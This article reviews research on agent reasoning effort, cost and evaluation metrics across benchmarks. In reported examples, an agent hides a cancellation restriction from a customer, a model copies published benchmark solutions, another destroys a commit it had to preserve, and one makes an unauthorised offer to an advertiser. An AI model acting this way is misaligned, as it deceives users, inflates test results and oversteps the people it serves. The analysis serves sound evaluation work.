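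Li and colleagues offer an explanation that a test of the plan alone would miss. In one shop task, a customer wanted to cancel a garden hose that was part of a larger order. Without the think tool, the agent warned that it could cancel only the whole order, and the customer kept the order. With the tool, the agent privately noted what it needed to confirm, then asked for the reason for the cancellation without mentioning the restriction. The customer confirmed, not knowing that the other items would be cancelled too. The cancellation call would have been valid, and the customer had approved it.

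To test whether missing information was the cause, the researchers inserted the facts the customer had lacked into failed conversations, just before the decision that led to the first database change. This corrected the agent's next change more often than inserting extra words or the agent's private thoughts did. Instructing the agent to disclose such facts also reduced the damage from forced thinking.

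## Choosing reasoning effort for long agent tasks

An effort setting applies to every step of an agent's work, and a long task can take dozens of steps. At each step, the agent can reason about what a command would do or run it and find out, so reasoning can replace a quick experiment. Cuadron and colleagues examined this trade-off in *The Danger of Overthinking* (2025) and documented overthinking in agents that work on software.

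Kapoor, Stroebl and colleagues (2025), in *Holistic Agent Leaderboard*, ran four models from 2025 with less and with more reasoning on a wider range of benchmarks, covering coding, web browsing, science and customer service. In 21 of 36 comparisons, more reasoning did not improve accuracy. In the abstract, they describe this as higher effort "reducing accuracy in the majority of runs", and Sun and colleagues repeat the claim. But in the results section they count "equal or lower accuracy", so some of the 21 may be ties.

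More reasoning improved accuracy in the other 15 comparisons. If more reasoning were equally likely to help or hurt, a split at least as uneven as 21 to 15 would occur about 40% of the time. The result is therefore good evidence that more reasoning did not reliably help these agents, but weak evidence that it harmed them. Even "high" reasoning was modest by current standards, with a budget of 4,096 tokens for the three Claude models.

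### Eight models at several effort levels

The October 2026 study by Sun and colleagues is newer and much more detailed. They tested three sizes of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 (sol, terra and luna), Claude Sonnet 5 and four open models. Two of their benchmarks, AIME 2026 and GPQA Diamond, contain math and science questions that models answer in a single response. The other two contain long agent tasks, with 89 command-line jobs from Terminal-Bench and 44 real software problems from SWE-Bench Pro.

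On the mathematics problems, seven of the eight models did better at their highest tested reasoning level than at their lowest, by as much as 25 points. Results on the agent tasks were less consistent. The table shows the number of tasks solved at the lowest and highest levels, excluding runs with reasoning turned off. For the last column, the researchers blocked access to the published solutions.

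| Model | Terminal-Bench (89) | SWE-Bench Pro (44) | SWE-Bench Pro, solutions blocked (44) |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6-luna | 44 → 63 | 17 → 37 | 21 → 25 |
| GPT-5.6-terra | 58 → 66 | 25 → 32 | 22 → 27 |
| GPT-5.6-sol | 68 → 73 | 27 → 34 | 26 → 26 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 51 → 67 | 24 → 35 | 25 → 22 |
| GLM-5.2 | 64 → 64 | 29 → 31 | 24 → 19 |
| Inkling | 28 → 33 | 8 → 29 | 11 → 24 |
| Kimi K3 | 69 → 65 | 29 → 41 | 24 → 31 |
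| DeepSeek V4 Flash | 50 → 62 | 26 → 37 | 24 → 32 |

On Terminal-Bench, higher effort raised the average success rate by almost 9 percentage points, but individual models did not always improve with each increase in effort. Kimi K3 solved 72 tasks at high effort and 65 at maximum. Claude Sonnet 5 solved 67 tasks with thinking off, 51 at low effort and 67 at extra high. A test of Sonnet at only two levels could therefore show no difference (off versus extra high) or a gain of 18 percentage points (low versus extra high).

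Time and cost limits may have lowered the scores at high effort settings, since slower and more expensive runs are more likely to hit them. Each Terminal-Bench task has a time limit, and on SWE-Bench Pro the researchers counted any run that cost more than $5 as a failure, even if the code worked. A developer with looser limits could see larger gains from high effort.

### Lost successes

Total scores don't show how many tasks a model stops solving when its reasoning effort increases. GPT-5.6-sol solved 76 terminal tasks at high effort and 73 at extra high, because it gained 5 tasks and lost 8. All eight models lost at least one terminal task between their lowest and highest effort levels.

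These losses may be due to chance rather than the extra effort. Sun and colleagues ran each agent task only once per level, and if extra-high effort made no difference, a split at least as uneven as 5 to 8 would occur 58% of the time (McNemar's test). They therefore repeated the analysis on published runs of DeepSWE, a benchmark of 113 long software tasks, using four runs per task at each level. They counted a task as solved if any of the four runs passed, so a task was lost only if all four runs at the higher level failed.

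Even under this stricter rule, every model lost at least one task at each step from one effort level to the next. Claude Sonnet 5 had the largest reported net loss, gaining 7 tasks and losing 12 between high and extra-high effort. Chance would produce a split at least that uneven about 36% of the time.

Four runs also offer less protection than they seem to. Suppose the model solves a task with probability p in any single run, whatever the effort. The chance of at least one success in the first four runs and none in the next four is

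P(lost) = [1 − (1 − p)⁴] · (1 − p)⁴

This is only 6% for a task that the model solves half the time, but 25% for a hard task that it solves 16% of the time. Sun and colleagues acknowledge that losses recurred at rates comparable to chance, though they do not give the rate expected by chance. Individual lost tasks are not a reason to avoid high effort unless they stay lost over many more runs.

### Copying the published solution

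The difference between the table's last two columns is more troubling for anyone who uses benchmarks to choose an effort level. The original SWE-Bench Pro environment contains each project's history, which can include the correct fix. GPT-5.6-sol read that fix in 7 of the 44 tasks at low effort and in 33 at extra high.

In one task, the model with reasoning off wrote a working repair from the description and the code in 15 calls. At extra-high effort, it did the same work, then searched the project's history and found the official fix. It replaced its own file with a copy of the official one and checked that the two matched exactly. Both runs passed, but the first cost $0.19 and the second cost $1.00.

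Higher effort raised the eight models' average success rate by 26 points when the solutions were available but by only 8 points when they were blocked, so about two-thirds of the apparent benefit disappeared. This figure is rough, partly because the block also cut off most of the internet, including pages an engineer might legitimately consult. GPT-5.6-sol also wasted some of its work by repeatedly trying to look up the answer, in 4 tasks at low effort and 30 at extra high.

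High effort may still help a developer whose problems have no published solution, but the original version of this benchmark greatly overstates the benefit. Anyone running a similar test can search the logs for commands that read later versions of the code and compare how often they occur at each effort level.

### What higher effort costs

Sun and colleagues measured the cost of effort that brings no extra success by looking only at tasks that a model solved at every effort level. On the original SWE-Bench Pro, GPT-5.6-sol's average cost for these tasks rose from $0.27 at low effort to $1.24 at extra high. The largest increase across all models and benchmarks was 42-fold.

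Reasoning tokens account for only part of the increase. At extra-high effort, GPT-5.6-sol made 28.4 calls per task instead of 14.7, and in each call the model had to process the whole conversation so far. If every call adds k tokens to the conversation, then T calls process

k · (1 + 2 + … + T) = k · T(T + 1) / 2

input tokens. Doubling the number of calls therefore roughly quadruples the input. For GPT-5.6-sol, the formula predicts 3.6 times as much input at extra-high effort, and its input charges actually rose from $0.17 to $0.60, or about 3.5 times.

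Turning reasoning off can be expensive for the same reason. On tasks it solved at every effort level, GPT-5.6-luna averaged 21.5 calls with reasoning off and 5.4 at low effort. The runs without reasoning cost 4.6 times as much, because the longer conversations added more to the bill than the saved reasoning tokens took off.

Waiting for the agent also takes up the user's time. Sun and colleagues valued that time at $33.54 an hour, the average US wage, and assumed that the user does nothing else while waiting. Under this assumption, the cost for GPT-5.6-sol rises from $1.24 to $4.62. The added waiting cost doesn't apply when an agent runs overnight.

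### More checking, sometimes of the wrong thing

Some of the additional calls go to self-checking. Sun and colleagues had Claude Sonnet 5 label the steps in a sample of runs. They found that models made more checks at high effort, both on tasks they solved at both effort levels and on tasks they failed at both. On terminal tasks that Sonnet solved at both levels, the average rose from 6.6 checks to 12.3.

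Kapoor and colleagues found that runs in which agents checked their results were 13% to 87% more likely to succeed, depending on the benchmark. The two findings are compatible. An agent may find it easier to check its work on tasks where it is already doing well, so the correlation does not mean that more checks would turn failures into successes.

A check also helps only if it covers what the task requires. In one terminal task, GLM-5.2 had to clean up a code repository while preserving a particular commit (a saved version of the code). The lower-effort run passed. At maximum effort, the model checked its work more often but rewrote the repository's history and destroyed the commit.

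### Starting low and retrying at high effort

Many tasks don't need high effort, so ideally agents would use it only where it helps. Sun and colleagues first asked the models to choose their own effort level from the task description, but their choices were no more reliable than assigning levels at random.

Their second policy, *naïve laddering*, needs no prediction. The agent first attempts the task at its lowest reasoning level. If an outside check shows that the attempt failed, the agent starts over at the highest level. On Terminal-Bench, this raised GPT-5.6-sol's success rate from 83.0% at fixed extra-high effort to 88.6% and cut the cost by 17%. For Kimi K3, success rose from 73.0% to 84.3% and the cost fell by 31%.

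The researchers report that laddering matched or beat fixed high effort for every model on every benchmark. This was guaranteed by their method, because they calculated the results from existing runs and counted a task as solved if either the low run or the high run had solved it. Laddering's advantage over fixed high effort therefore equals the number of lost successes (tasks that only the low run solved), which is about five for GPT-5.6-sol. If those losses were chance failures, any second attempt could have recovered some of them.

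The cost, unlike the success rate, could have gone either way. If an attempt costs c_L at low effort and c_H at high effort, and low effort solves a share p_L of the tasks, laddering costs c_L + (1 − p_L) · c_H on average. This is less than c_H when

p_L > c_L / c_H

Laddering means trying each task at low effort first and retrying failures at high effort. If a low-effort attempt costs a quarter as much as a high-effort one, laddering saves money only when low effort solves more than 25% of the tasks. In practice the threshold is somewhat higher, because the tasks that need a retry tend to be more expensive. On Terminal-Bench, laddering saved money for four models and cost more for the other four, including 88% more for DeepSeek V4 Flash.

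For a fair comparison, the alternative to laddering must also get a second attempt and an outside check. Sun and colleagues made this comparison with the DeepSWE runs. The last column below shows the additional cost of two high-effort attempts over laddering, divided by the additional success.

| Model | Low, then low | Low, then high | High, then high | Cost per additional task solved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
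| GPT-5.6-luna | 2.8% ($0.03) | 57.1% ($0.31) | 70.6% ($0.43) | $0.87 |
| GPT-5.6-terra | 34.7% ($0.61) | 64.6% ($1.69) | 72.0% ($2.38) | $9 |
| GPT-5.6-sol | 59.6% ($1.69) | 76.8% ($3.80) | 79.9% ($6.04) | $73 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 43.8% ($3.81) | 59.0% ($10.99) | 64.2% ($17.61) | $127 |
| GLM-5.2 | 52.7% ($4.78) | 57.5% ($5.50) | 61.5% ($6.14) | $16 |

Two high-effort attempts solved the most tasks for every model, but whether they are worth the price depends on the model. GPT-5.6-luna solves almost nothing at low effort, so laddering up from low effort saves little and gives up 13.5 points. For Claude Sonnet 5, laddering is sensible unless solving one more task is worth over $127.

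Laddering also depends on a check that software can run, such as a test suite, and many jobs have no such check. *Evaluating AI Agents on Constructing Financial Spreadsheets Beyond Simple Verifiability* (Poeltl, Yen and colleagues, 2026) describes a company valuation in which Excel's standard function gives the value on 31 December 2026, but the task asks for the value on 20 July 2027. An agent that forgets to adjust for the date still gets a plausible number. The researchers could catch the error because experts had prepared the answers in advance, but an employer who needs a new valuation has no answer to compare it with.

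### Office work, where effort clearly helps some models

Higher effort also brought large gains to two models in a test of office work. *CoworkerBench* (Barres, Mekala and colleagues, 2026) places agents in simulated companies for a working day, with email, chat, calendars, and colleagues played by another model. The 100 tasks are technically simple, but dealing with other people makes them difficult. For example, the agent has to work out whose approval it needs and what it may tell a customer. Each task has several checks, and the agent must pass all of them.

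The researchers ran nine models at two effort levels, with three runs per task. At the higher level, Claude Opus 5.5 gained 26.3 points and OpenAI's Astra 6.2 gained 13.5. The other seven gained between 1.7 and 8.7 points, too little to confirm a benefit for any one model. But all nine scores rose, which would happen by chance less than 1% of the time.

| Model | Gain in success rate (points) | Reasoning tokens per run | Calls per run | Cost per run |
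|---|---|---|---|---|
| Opus 5.5 | 26.3 | 751 → 42,737 | 16 → 47 | $0.33 → $2.55 |
| Astra 6.2 | 13.5 | 6 → 9,637 | 22 → 53 | $0.43 → $2.28 |
| Fable 5.2 | 8.7 | 2,571 → 71,745 | 18 → 67 | $1.05 → $7.54 |
| Grok 4.7 | 8.0 | 3,909 → 25,528 | 18 → 35 | $0.49 → $1.46 |
| Gemini 4 Carbon | 7.3 | 11,101 → 41,299 | 36 → 37 | $1.01 → $1.38 |
| Astra 6 | 6.3 | 112 → 20,540 | 34 → 66 | $1.70 → $7.33 |
| Kimi K3.1 | 4.3 | 1,848 → 11,124 | 19 → 34 | $0.30 → $0.69 |
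| DeepSeek 4.1 | 1.7 | 11,666 → 25,676 | 37 → 44 | $0.06 → $0.09 |
| Muse Wonder 1.0 | 1.7 | 2,545 → 7,216 | 29 → 37 | $0.91 → $1.58 |

The gap between each model's two settings is part of the explanation. At low effort, Opus hardly reasoned and made few calls, so the higher setting changed its behavior completely. DeepSeek already reasoned a good deal at its low setting, and the higher setting only about doubled that. Barres and colleagues report that models whose reasoning grew most tended to gain most. Astra 6 is an exception, with a very large relative increase in reasoning and a gain of only 6.3 points.

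The simulation also understates the delay from long reasoning, because each call takes 30 seconds of simulated time however long the model thinks. In a real office, a model that thought for several minutes before each reply could miss a deadline that it met in the simulation.

Higher effort cut failures by 30% on checks for things the agent must do, but by only 10% on checks for things it must not do. In one task, Astra 6.2 managed a television station's schedule. At maximum effort it updated the listings and informed everyone, but in two of three runs it also offered an advertiser a new slot without the sales manager's approval. The evidence that the two kinds of check differ is not conclusive, since the gap in points was just short of significant in a task-by-task comparison (p = 0.052).

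The advertiser's email also shows a limit of laddering. Sun and colleagues could give every retry a fresh copy of the task, but an advertiser can't take back an offer that a customer has read. At maximum effort, Astra 6.2 solved 84% of the tasks in at least one of three runs, but only 50% in all three. The 84% figure is relevant if failed attempts are harmless and someone can recognise them, and the 50% figure is relevant if every attempt has real consequences.

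Recognising a failed attempt is hard even for strong models. Barres and colleagues asked five of the models they had evaluated to judge whether an agent had handled a day well, without showing them the list of checks. Four of the five objected to only 22% to 38% of the failed runs.

A check that weak could cancel out the benefit of laddering. On Terminal-Bench, GPT-5.6-sol solved 68 tasks at low effort, and retries solved about 10 more. If the check had detected only 30% of the failures, retries would have solved about 3 more. The total would then be 71, fewer than the 73 the model solved with one attempt at extra-high effort.

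### Searching through unfamiliar tools

More effort can also help an agent that has to find out how its tools work. In *ScrambleToolBench*, Toh, Majumder and colleagues (2026) gave agents 28 tools with meaningless names such as `fn_x9`, so the agents had to discover what each tool did by trying it over a series of five tasks. On average, the 15 models completed the whole series in 93% of attempts with normal names and 32% with meaningless ones.

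In a harder version, some of the tool names are shuffled between tasks. An agent that has kept a list of what each name did can use it to find the tool it needs. Suppose it needs the file reader, but that tool's old name now tests network connections. The agent should next try the network tool's old name, which must also have changed, and continue this way until it reaches the file reader. This avoids trying names that have stayed the same. The agents rarely did this, and instead kept using outdated names or tried tools one after another.

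Toh and colleagues found that higher reasoning modes raised completion rates, but the models searched more exhaustively instead of switching to the shorter method, and they used many more tokens. This gain should last only as long as trying a tool is safe and uses few resources. Some of the tasks must be finished within a few steps of a trigger, which penalises exhaustive search. The penalty would be greater with a tool that issues refunds.

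### Working with teammates

*Measuring AI Agents as Teammates with Collaborative Intelligence* (Wu, Pappu and colleagues, 2026) tested six models at their lightest reasoning setting and at high effort. Each of the 240 tasks puts the model in a small team where one member follows a script that creates a problem. A model's score counts only the tasks it can solve alone when given all the facts.

Reasoning effort had opposite effects on two of the eight kinds of task, initiative and conflict. Initiative tasks involve a need that nobody is assigned to meet. For example, a supplier announces a price rise while a colleague with an approved order is on leave, and a good teammate places the order early. In conflict tasks, a teammate demands an unfavourable split of resources and threatens to walk away.

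| Model | Overall | Initiative | Conflict | Cost at high effort |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 4 Argon | 76.6 → 82.2 | 73 → 98 | 30 → 18 | 3.3 times |
| GPT-6 Astra | 76.5 → 79.4 | 87 → 97 | 16 → 13 | 4.3 times |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 74.5 → 78.7 | 80 → 98 | 19 → 16 | 4.4 times |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 71.0 → 76.8 | 72 → 90 | 8 → 3 | 4.8 times |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 65.2 → 67.9 | 55 → 61 | 15 → 5 | 2.9 times |
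| Kimi K3.1 Pro | 59.9 → 56.1 | 52 → 27 | 10 → 9 | 1.0 times |

Five models improved overall, and their initiative scores rose by about 15 points on average. When models failed to take initiative, it was mostly because they didn't notice the need, so a model that inspects more of the shared files and messages is more likely to succeed.

Kimi K3.1 Pro did the reverse. At high effort it wrote 26% more text in the initiative tasks but made 54 tool calls per run instead of 89. It stuck to its assigned work, read less of the shared workspace, and did not mention the problem in any of its failed runs. Kimi K3.1 made more calls at higher effort on CoworkerBench, so the drop in tool calls is not a fixed trait of the Kimi family.

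In the conflict tasks, all six scores fell because the models gave in more often. In 66 pairs of runs, a model conceded only at high effort, and in 37 it conceded only at the lighter setting (p = 0.006). The drop looks worse than it is because Wu and colleagues score these tasks partly on firmness, and when models conceded, the deals were still worth 93% of the best possible total for the two sides. Higher effort may have made the models more accommodating without lowering the team's total much.

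### Matching the effort level to the task

In these studies, higher effort helped most clearly when an agent had been failing because it left something undone or unread, and the higher setting led it to look further. It helped less when the agent did something it should have refrained from, such as making an unauthorised promise. Models that already did well at low effort had less to gain, but a low starting score did not guarantee improvement. On CoworkerBench, DeepSeek 4.1 succeeded in only 16% of runs at low effort and barely improved at higher effort.

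For a flood-forecasting agent, a tester could therefore start by reading failed runs at low effort. If the agent never opened the file that lists closed roads, the tester could try a higher level. If it sent a public warning without approval, the developer should require approval in the software at every effort level. The tester should also count tool calls at each level, because a drop like Kimi's can be a sign that the agent is reasoning about files it has not read.

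A higher success rate may not justify the cost of higher effort. If higher effort raises the success rate by Δp and the cost of a run by ΔC, each additional success costs ΔC / Δp. On CoworkerBench, each additional success costs about $8 with Opus 5.5 and about $75 with Fable 5.2. Changing the model can be more cost-effective than raising the effort. Astra 6.2 at low effort succeeded in 55.1% of runs for $0.43 each, while Opus 5.5 at maximum effort succeeded in 47.0% for $2.55 each.

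## What average accuracy hides, and how to report both qualities

Chen and colleagues recommend measuring both the plans and the reasoning behind them, but they scored only the plans. Their tables still contain good examples of what an average can hide, and the counts are small enough to check by hand.

### Averages over prompting methods

Averaged over the five prompting methods, Qwen3-Max got 61.5% of its plans right and Qwen3-Max-Thinking, which had extra training, got 61.8%. The averages are close because the thinking version's gains under some methods were nearly offset by losses under others. It was 3.9 points ahead under chain of thought and 1.7 ahead under direct prompting, but 1.7 behind under each of the two search methods and 0.9 behind under ReAct. Overall, it got 3 more plans right out of 1,165.

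Each of these differences could be chance, so the Qwen pair shows how opposite effects can cancel in an average but doesn't prove a real reversal. *When Built-in Thinking Helps and Hurts* has better evidence. It uses IFEval, a set of 541 prompts with instructions that a program can check, such as writing exactly 100 words or using no commas. Tencent's Hunyuan-7B scored 63.4% both with and without thinking, yet the outcome changed on 23.5% of the prompts. Thinking raised the pass rate by 10.6 points on instructions that require planning across the whole answer and lowered it by 9.2 points on those that require exact local form.

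The same split appeared in all four Hunyuan models. The instruction groups were based on Qwen3's results, so the Hunyuan models were a fair test of the grouping. Longer answers explain much of the loss on exact form. In the Qwen3 models, the loss shrank from 8.5 points to about 2 when only answers of similar length were compared. Some of the outcomes that changed might also have changed after any small edit to the prompt.

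Writing a workflow plan takes both planning, to put the tools in order, and exactness, to copy a file name correctly. A single score for the whole plan could stay the same even if planning improved and exactness got worse.

One unusual result can also decide which model ranks higher. The table counts correct plans for the two DeepSeek models.

| | DeepSeek-R1 | DeepSeek-V3.2 | Leader |
|---|---|---|---|
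| All five methods (1,165 plans) | 609 | 560 | R1, by 4.2 points |
| Without chain of thought (932 plans) | 463 | 476 | V3.2, by 1.4 points |
| Best method for each model (233 plans) | 146 | 144 | R1, by 0.9 points |

R1's lead in the first row comes entirely from V3.2's sharp drop in accuracy with chain-of-thought prompting. If V3.2's JSON-mode result replaces that score, V3.2 leads by 1.0 point, though no R1 result was replaced in the same way. The five-method average is the accuracy a user would expect from picking a prompting method at random. A developer who tries all five and keeps the best would find the two models practically equal.

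Averages over tasks have the same weakness. In *SyntaxBench*, Larni, Nahed and colleagues (2026) tested open models on six exact operations on text, such as counting letters, with the answers in JSON. With thinking on and four examples in the prompt, gpt-oss-20b averaged 81.8% and Gemma4-31B averaged 71.2%. About 8 points of that 10.6-point gap came from a single task, counting the single-letter changes that turn one word into another. gpt-oss-20b's lead matters little to a developer who doesn't need that operation.

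### Averages over models and failures

Chain of thought raised the average exact match of the 14 models in DisasterBench from 44.9% to 51.4%, a gain of 6.5 points. But V3.2 lost 51 of its 135 correct plans, or 22 points, so choosing chain of thought for V3.2 because of the average would have been a serious mistake. Without V3.2, the average gain would be 8.7 points.

The average also depends on which models are tested. ReAct has the highest average of the five methods, at 54.3%, but it was the best method for only five of the 14 models. Without the three small Ministral models, chain of thought averages slightly more than ReAct, at 57.7% to 57.1%. A fair summary of a prompting method therefore gives the change for every model.

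Even with the same method, two models can have equal accuracy but different problems. Under RAP, a search method that builds a tree of partial plans, the two DeepSeek models score similarly on both of the usual measures.

| RAP, number of tasks (of 233) | DeepSeek-V3.2 | DeepSeek-R1 |
|---|---|---|
| Exact match | 80 | 82 |
| All tools and step numbers right | 95 | 90 |
| First failure: stopped early | 70 | 13 |
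| First failure: parameters | 53 | 104 |
| First failure: wrong tool | 22 | 32 |

The 70 plans that V3.2 ended too early were correct up to that point, so a developer could use software to check whether the last step produces the kind of result the user asked for and to tell the model to continue if it doesn't. If this led both models to complete every such plan correctly, V3.2 would solve 150 tasks and R1 only 95. For R1, reading the 104 parameter errors first makes more sense.

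### Instruction-following after reasoning training

A model can also improve on the average its developers watch while getting worse at something they don't measure. When Yin and colleagues trained a model to reason, it made up more tools as its tool-calling scores rose. In *Scaling Reasoning, Losing Control*, Fu, Gu and colleagues (2025) looked for a similar loss in instruction-following. Their benchmark, MathIF, has 420 mathematics problems, each with one to three instructions that a program can check, such as answering in lowercase.

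They used several methods to train four small models on mathematical reasoning. The table shows the results for Qwen2.5-7B, which had the largest losses. Imitation here means training on long chains of thought from a stronger model.

| Training of Qwen2.5-7B | Followed every instruction | Average on mathematics tests |
|---|---|---|
| None | 16.0% | 13.6% |
| Imitation | 7.9% | 23.1% |
| Imitation, then reinforcement learning | 7.6% | 32.8% |
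| Reinforcement learning only | 10.5% | 28.4% |
| Reinforcement learning with a small format reward | 14.5% | 24.8% |

The format reward gave models 0.1 for marking off their reasoning with special tokens, which had nothing to do with the users' instructions. Without this reward, instruction-following fell in all 12 combinations of model and training. But the other three models started at about 10% and lost at most 2.1 points, too little to establish a loss for any one of them. Adding the reward preserved most of Qwen2.5-7B's instruction-following but somewhat reduced its performance in mathematics. It made almost no difference to the two models that specialize in mathematics.

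Fu and colleagues also tried a remedy that needs no training. They repeated the instructions at the end of the model's reasoning, just before the answer. Qwen3-32B then followed every instruction in 59.3% of responses instead of 43.8%, but its share of correct solutions fell from 70.0% to 63.8%. These totals can't tell us whether the model gave more answers that were both correct and compliant. If a share *a* of responses is correct and a share *b* is compliant, the share that is both lies between

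max(0, a + b − 1) and min(a, b)

which means anything from 14% to 44% before the change and from 23% to 59% after it. A tester can settle the question by counting the responses that meet both conditions, only the first, only the second, and neither.

Fu and colleagues made this four-way count for four other models and found that responses that were both correct and compliant were rarer than those that were only correct or those that were only compliant. They take this as a sign that models sacrifice one goal for the other. But when both success rates are below half, the same pattern appears even if correctness and compliance are unrelated. DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B was compliant in 22% of responses and correct in 36%. If the two were unrelated, 8% of responses would be both, 14% only compliant and 28% only correct. Evidence for a trade-off would be a lower share of correct answers among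 compliant responses than among the others.

Other studies suggest the loss is common but not universal. *When Thinking Fails* (2025) tested 15 models and found that explicit reasoning can reduce instruction-following. In *When Built-in Thinking Helps and Hurts*, thinking lowered the IFEval scores of all five Qwen3 models by 0.6 to 3.5 points but raised the scores of three of the four Hunyuan models.

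Training a model to follow instructions can also weaken its mathematical reasoning. In *Verifier-Induced Support Reshaping in On-Policy Optimization* (2026), a model trained first on mathematics and then on instruction-following lost much of its mathematical gain in the second stage. A strong enough penalty for drifting from the earlier model preserved most of that gain, but gave the smallest improvement in following instructions. A developer who adds either kind of training should therefore rerun the tests for the other.

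### Combining form and content in one score

Some benchmarks already measure both form and content. *The Structured Output Benchmark* (Singh, Khurdula and colleagues, 2026) tested how well 21 models extract facts from documents into JSON, with reasoning turned off or set as low as possible. The best models' output almost always matched the schema, but even the best model got only 83.0% of individual values right on text. The overall ranking also shows how a combined score can mislead.

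| | GPT-5.4 | GLM-4.7 |
|---|---|---|
| Valid under the schema | 99.3% | 96.5% |
| Individual values correct | 79.8% | 80.4% |
| Whole response correct | 46.9% | 50.8% |
| Whole response correct, among valid responses | 47% | 53% |
| Overall score | 87.0% | 86.1% |

GPT-5.4 ranks above GLM-4.7 even though GLM-4.7 gets more whole responses right. The overall score averages seven measures, four of which concern the structure of the output. A company that can retry invalid responses may prefer GLM-4.7, while one that can't may value GPT-5.4's reliability. The average also gives text a weight of 93%, so the low scores on meeting transcripts, where no model got more than 23.7% of values right, barely affect it. Singh and colleagues work for a company whose model is in the ranking, which is another reason to look at the separate measures.

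They set the content scores to zero whenever a response breaks the schema. This is sensible if the application would reject that response, but the content score then falls both when the schema is broken and when the content is wrong, so the validity rate needs to appear beside it. *LLMStructBench* (2026) separates these two kinds of error and found that different prompting strategies shift errors from one kind to the other.

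Developers face the same choice when they design a reward for training. *Monitorable Chart Reasoning Agents via Verifiable Process Rewards* (2026) gives one point each for format, suitable length and a correct answer. *Small LLMs Do Not Learn a Generalizable Theory of Mind* (2025) gives 0.1 for the format and adds 1 for a correct answer only if the format is right. *SO-Bench* (2025), a benchmark of structured output from images, multiplies field accuracy by 0.8 if the output breaks the schema. The table compares the reward for two imperfect outputs under each scheme, assuming the length is suitable and a program can still read the answer.

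| Reward | Right form, wrong content | Right content, wrong form |
|---|---|---|
| Sum of three points | 2 of 3 | 2 of 3 |
| Correctness counts only if the format is right | 0.1 of 1.1 | 0 |
| Field accuracy times a schema factor | 0 | 0.8 of 1 |

A reward that adds format points to correctness points gives a high score to a well-formatted wrong answer. This matters less under reinforcement learning methods that compare each attempt with other attempts at the same task. Once every attempt has the right format, the format points cancel out and only correctness affects how the attempts compare. On tasks that the model never solves, however, it can learn only from the format points.

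Some developers put form first. *RL-Struct* (2025) gives structure and validity more weight than correctness so that the model learns syntax before content. *A Graph-Based Reinforcement Learning Framework for Structured Drift Diagnosis and Recovery* (2026) uses eight checks of form and one of content. *Beyond Inference-Time Search* (2026) trains models to write programs that solve optimization problems. It rewards syntax, schema, structure and feasibility separately, and emphasizes structure mainly early in training.

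A rising reward can therefore mean little more than that the outputs are better formatted. In *SO-Bench*, reinforcement learning improved schema validity significantly but field accuracy only slightly. Developers should plot each part of the reward separately during training and not use the total to report whether reasoning improved.

### A reporting protocol

The measures below take a few extra runs and some expert time. The second row refers to the seven levels an output must pass, from parsing to achieving the user's goal.

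| Measure | How to obtain it | What it helps decide |
|---|---|---|
| Free-form reasoning score | Ask for the plan in prose and have an expert mark it | Whether the model can solve the task at all |
| Pass rate at each level | Check every output level by level | Where outputs start to fail |
| Success given sound reasoning | Divide the working outputs with sound reasoning by all the attempts with sound reasoning | Whether to repair the reasoning or the output |
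| First-failure counts | Record the earliest error in each failed output | What to repair first |
| Tasks gained and lost | Compare two settings task by task, with an interval | Whether a change is real, and what it breaks |
| Abstention | Include requests that no tool can fulfill | Whether the model acts when it should not |
| Cost per task and per success | Count tokens, calls and time, including failed runs | Whether a gain is worth paying for |

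Success given sound reasoning can only be measured when the reasoning and the output come from the same attempt. The expert should therefore grade what the model writes about each step alongside its plan, not the separate prose run in the first row.

*Say One Thing, Do Another?* (Dong, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) measures both qualities jointly for agents that operate phone apps. At each step, the agent writes its reasoning and then an action, such as tapping a button. A second model reads the reasoning and predicts the action it implies, and the researchers compare both actions with the correct one. They call it an *execution gap* when the reasoning implies the right action but the agent takes a wrong one, and a *reasoning gap* when the agent takes the right action but the reasoning implies another.

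The reasoning scored higher than the action in 14 of 18 combinations of model and dataset. Larger models had smaller gaps, but the largest, with 72 billion parameters, still had an execution gap above 10% of steps. *The belief-action gap in language model agents* (2026) describes a form of this failure in which an agent correctly reported that a direction was blocked and then chose it anyway, but it gives only three examples.

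The difference between the two total scores equals the execution gap minus the reasoning gap. If both gaps are 15%, the totals are identical and neither gap is visible, so a report needs to include both gaps as well as the totals.

The results also depend on the second model, which sees the screenshot as well as the reasoning. When the reasoning is vague, the second model may still infer the right action from the screenshot, and the agent then gets credit for reasoning it never wrote. A useful control would hide the reasoning and count how often the second model still predicts the right action. Dong and colleagues compared the second model's judgments with human annotators' on a sample of 1,800 steps, but they discarded the steps on which the annotators disagreed, which were probably the hardest to judge.

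Even random grading errors can make gaps appear where none exist. Suppose an agent's reasoning and actions always agree, and both are right on 70% of steps. If the grader misjudges the reasoning 10% of the time, the tester will see a reasoning gap of 7% (a tenth of the 70%) and an execution gap of 3% (a tenth of the 30%). Testers should estimate the grader's error rate on their own data before they interpret a small gap.

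When two settings run on the same *n* tasks, and one gains *g* tasks and loses *l*, the change in the success rate and its approximate 95% interval are

(g − l) / n ± 1.96 · √(g + l − (g − l)² / n) / n

Separate counts for different kinds of task can then show what went wrong. Larni and colleagues asked Qwen3.6-27B whether 800 strings were palindromes, which read the same in both directions. With four examples in the prompt, its accuracy was 95.2% without thinking and 88.6% with it. Their published figures imply that thinking made 55 correct answers wrong and 2 wrong answers correct. By the formula, that is a drop of 4.8 to 8.4 points. Every response parsed, so formatting did not cause the drop. Nearly all the losses were palindromes that the model failed to recognize, while its accuracy on the other strings stayed close to 100%. Thinking helped when the prompt had no examples, so the loss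 is specific to one prompt and not true of the model in general.

### Two systems with equal accuracy

In this invented example, an emergency agency tests two flood-planning systems on 200 tasks, and each produces a working result on 120 of them. To keep the arithmetic simple, every output that works has also passed all the earlier levels.

| | System A | System B |
|---|---|---|
| Correct plan in prose (separate run) | 168 | 128 |
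| Output fits the schema | 196 | 199 |
| … and has the right tools | 172 | 132 |
| … and the right values | 164 | 126 |
| … and the right links between steps | 124 | 123 |
| … and runs and achieves the goal | 120 | 120 |
| Sound reasoning in the same attempt | 170 | 125 |
| Sound reasoning and a working output | 115 | 114 |
| Needless calls on 50 extra requests that no tool fits | 14 | 5 |
| Cost per task | $0.30 | $0.12 |

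The drop from one level to the next is the number of outputs that first failed there. A loses 40 outputs at the links between steps, and B loses 67 at the choice of tools. Given sound reasoning, A succeeds on 115 of 170 outputs, or 68% (95% interval 61% to 75%), and B on 114 of 125, or 91% (86% to 96%). A's plans are therefore usually sound but often written out incorrectly, while B more often has the wrong plan but usually writes out its sound plans correctly.

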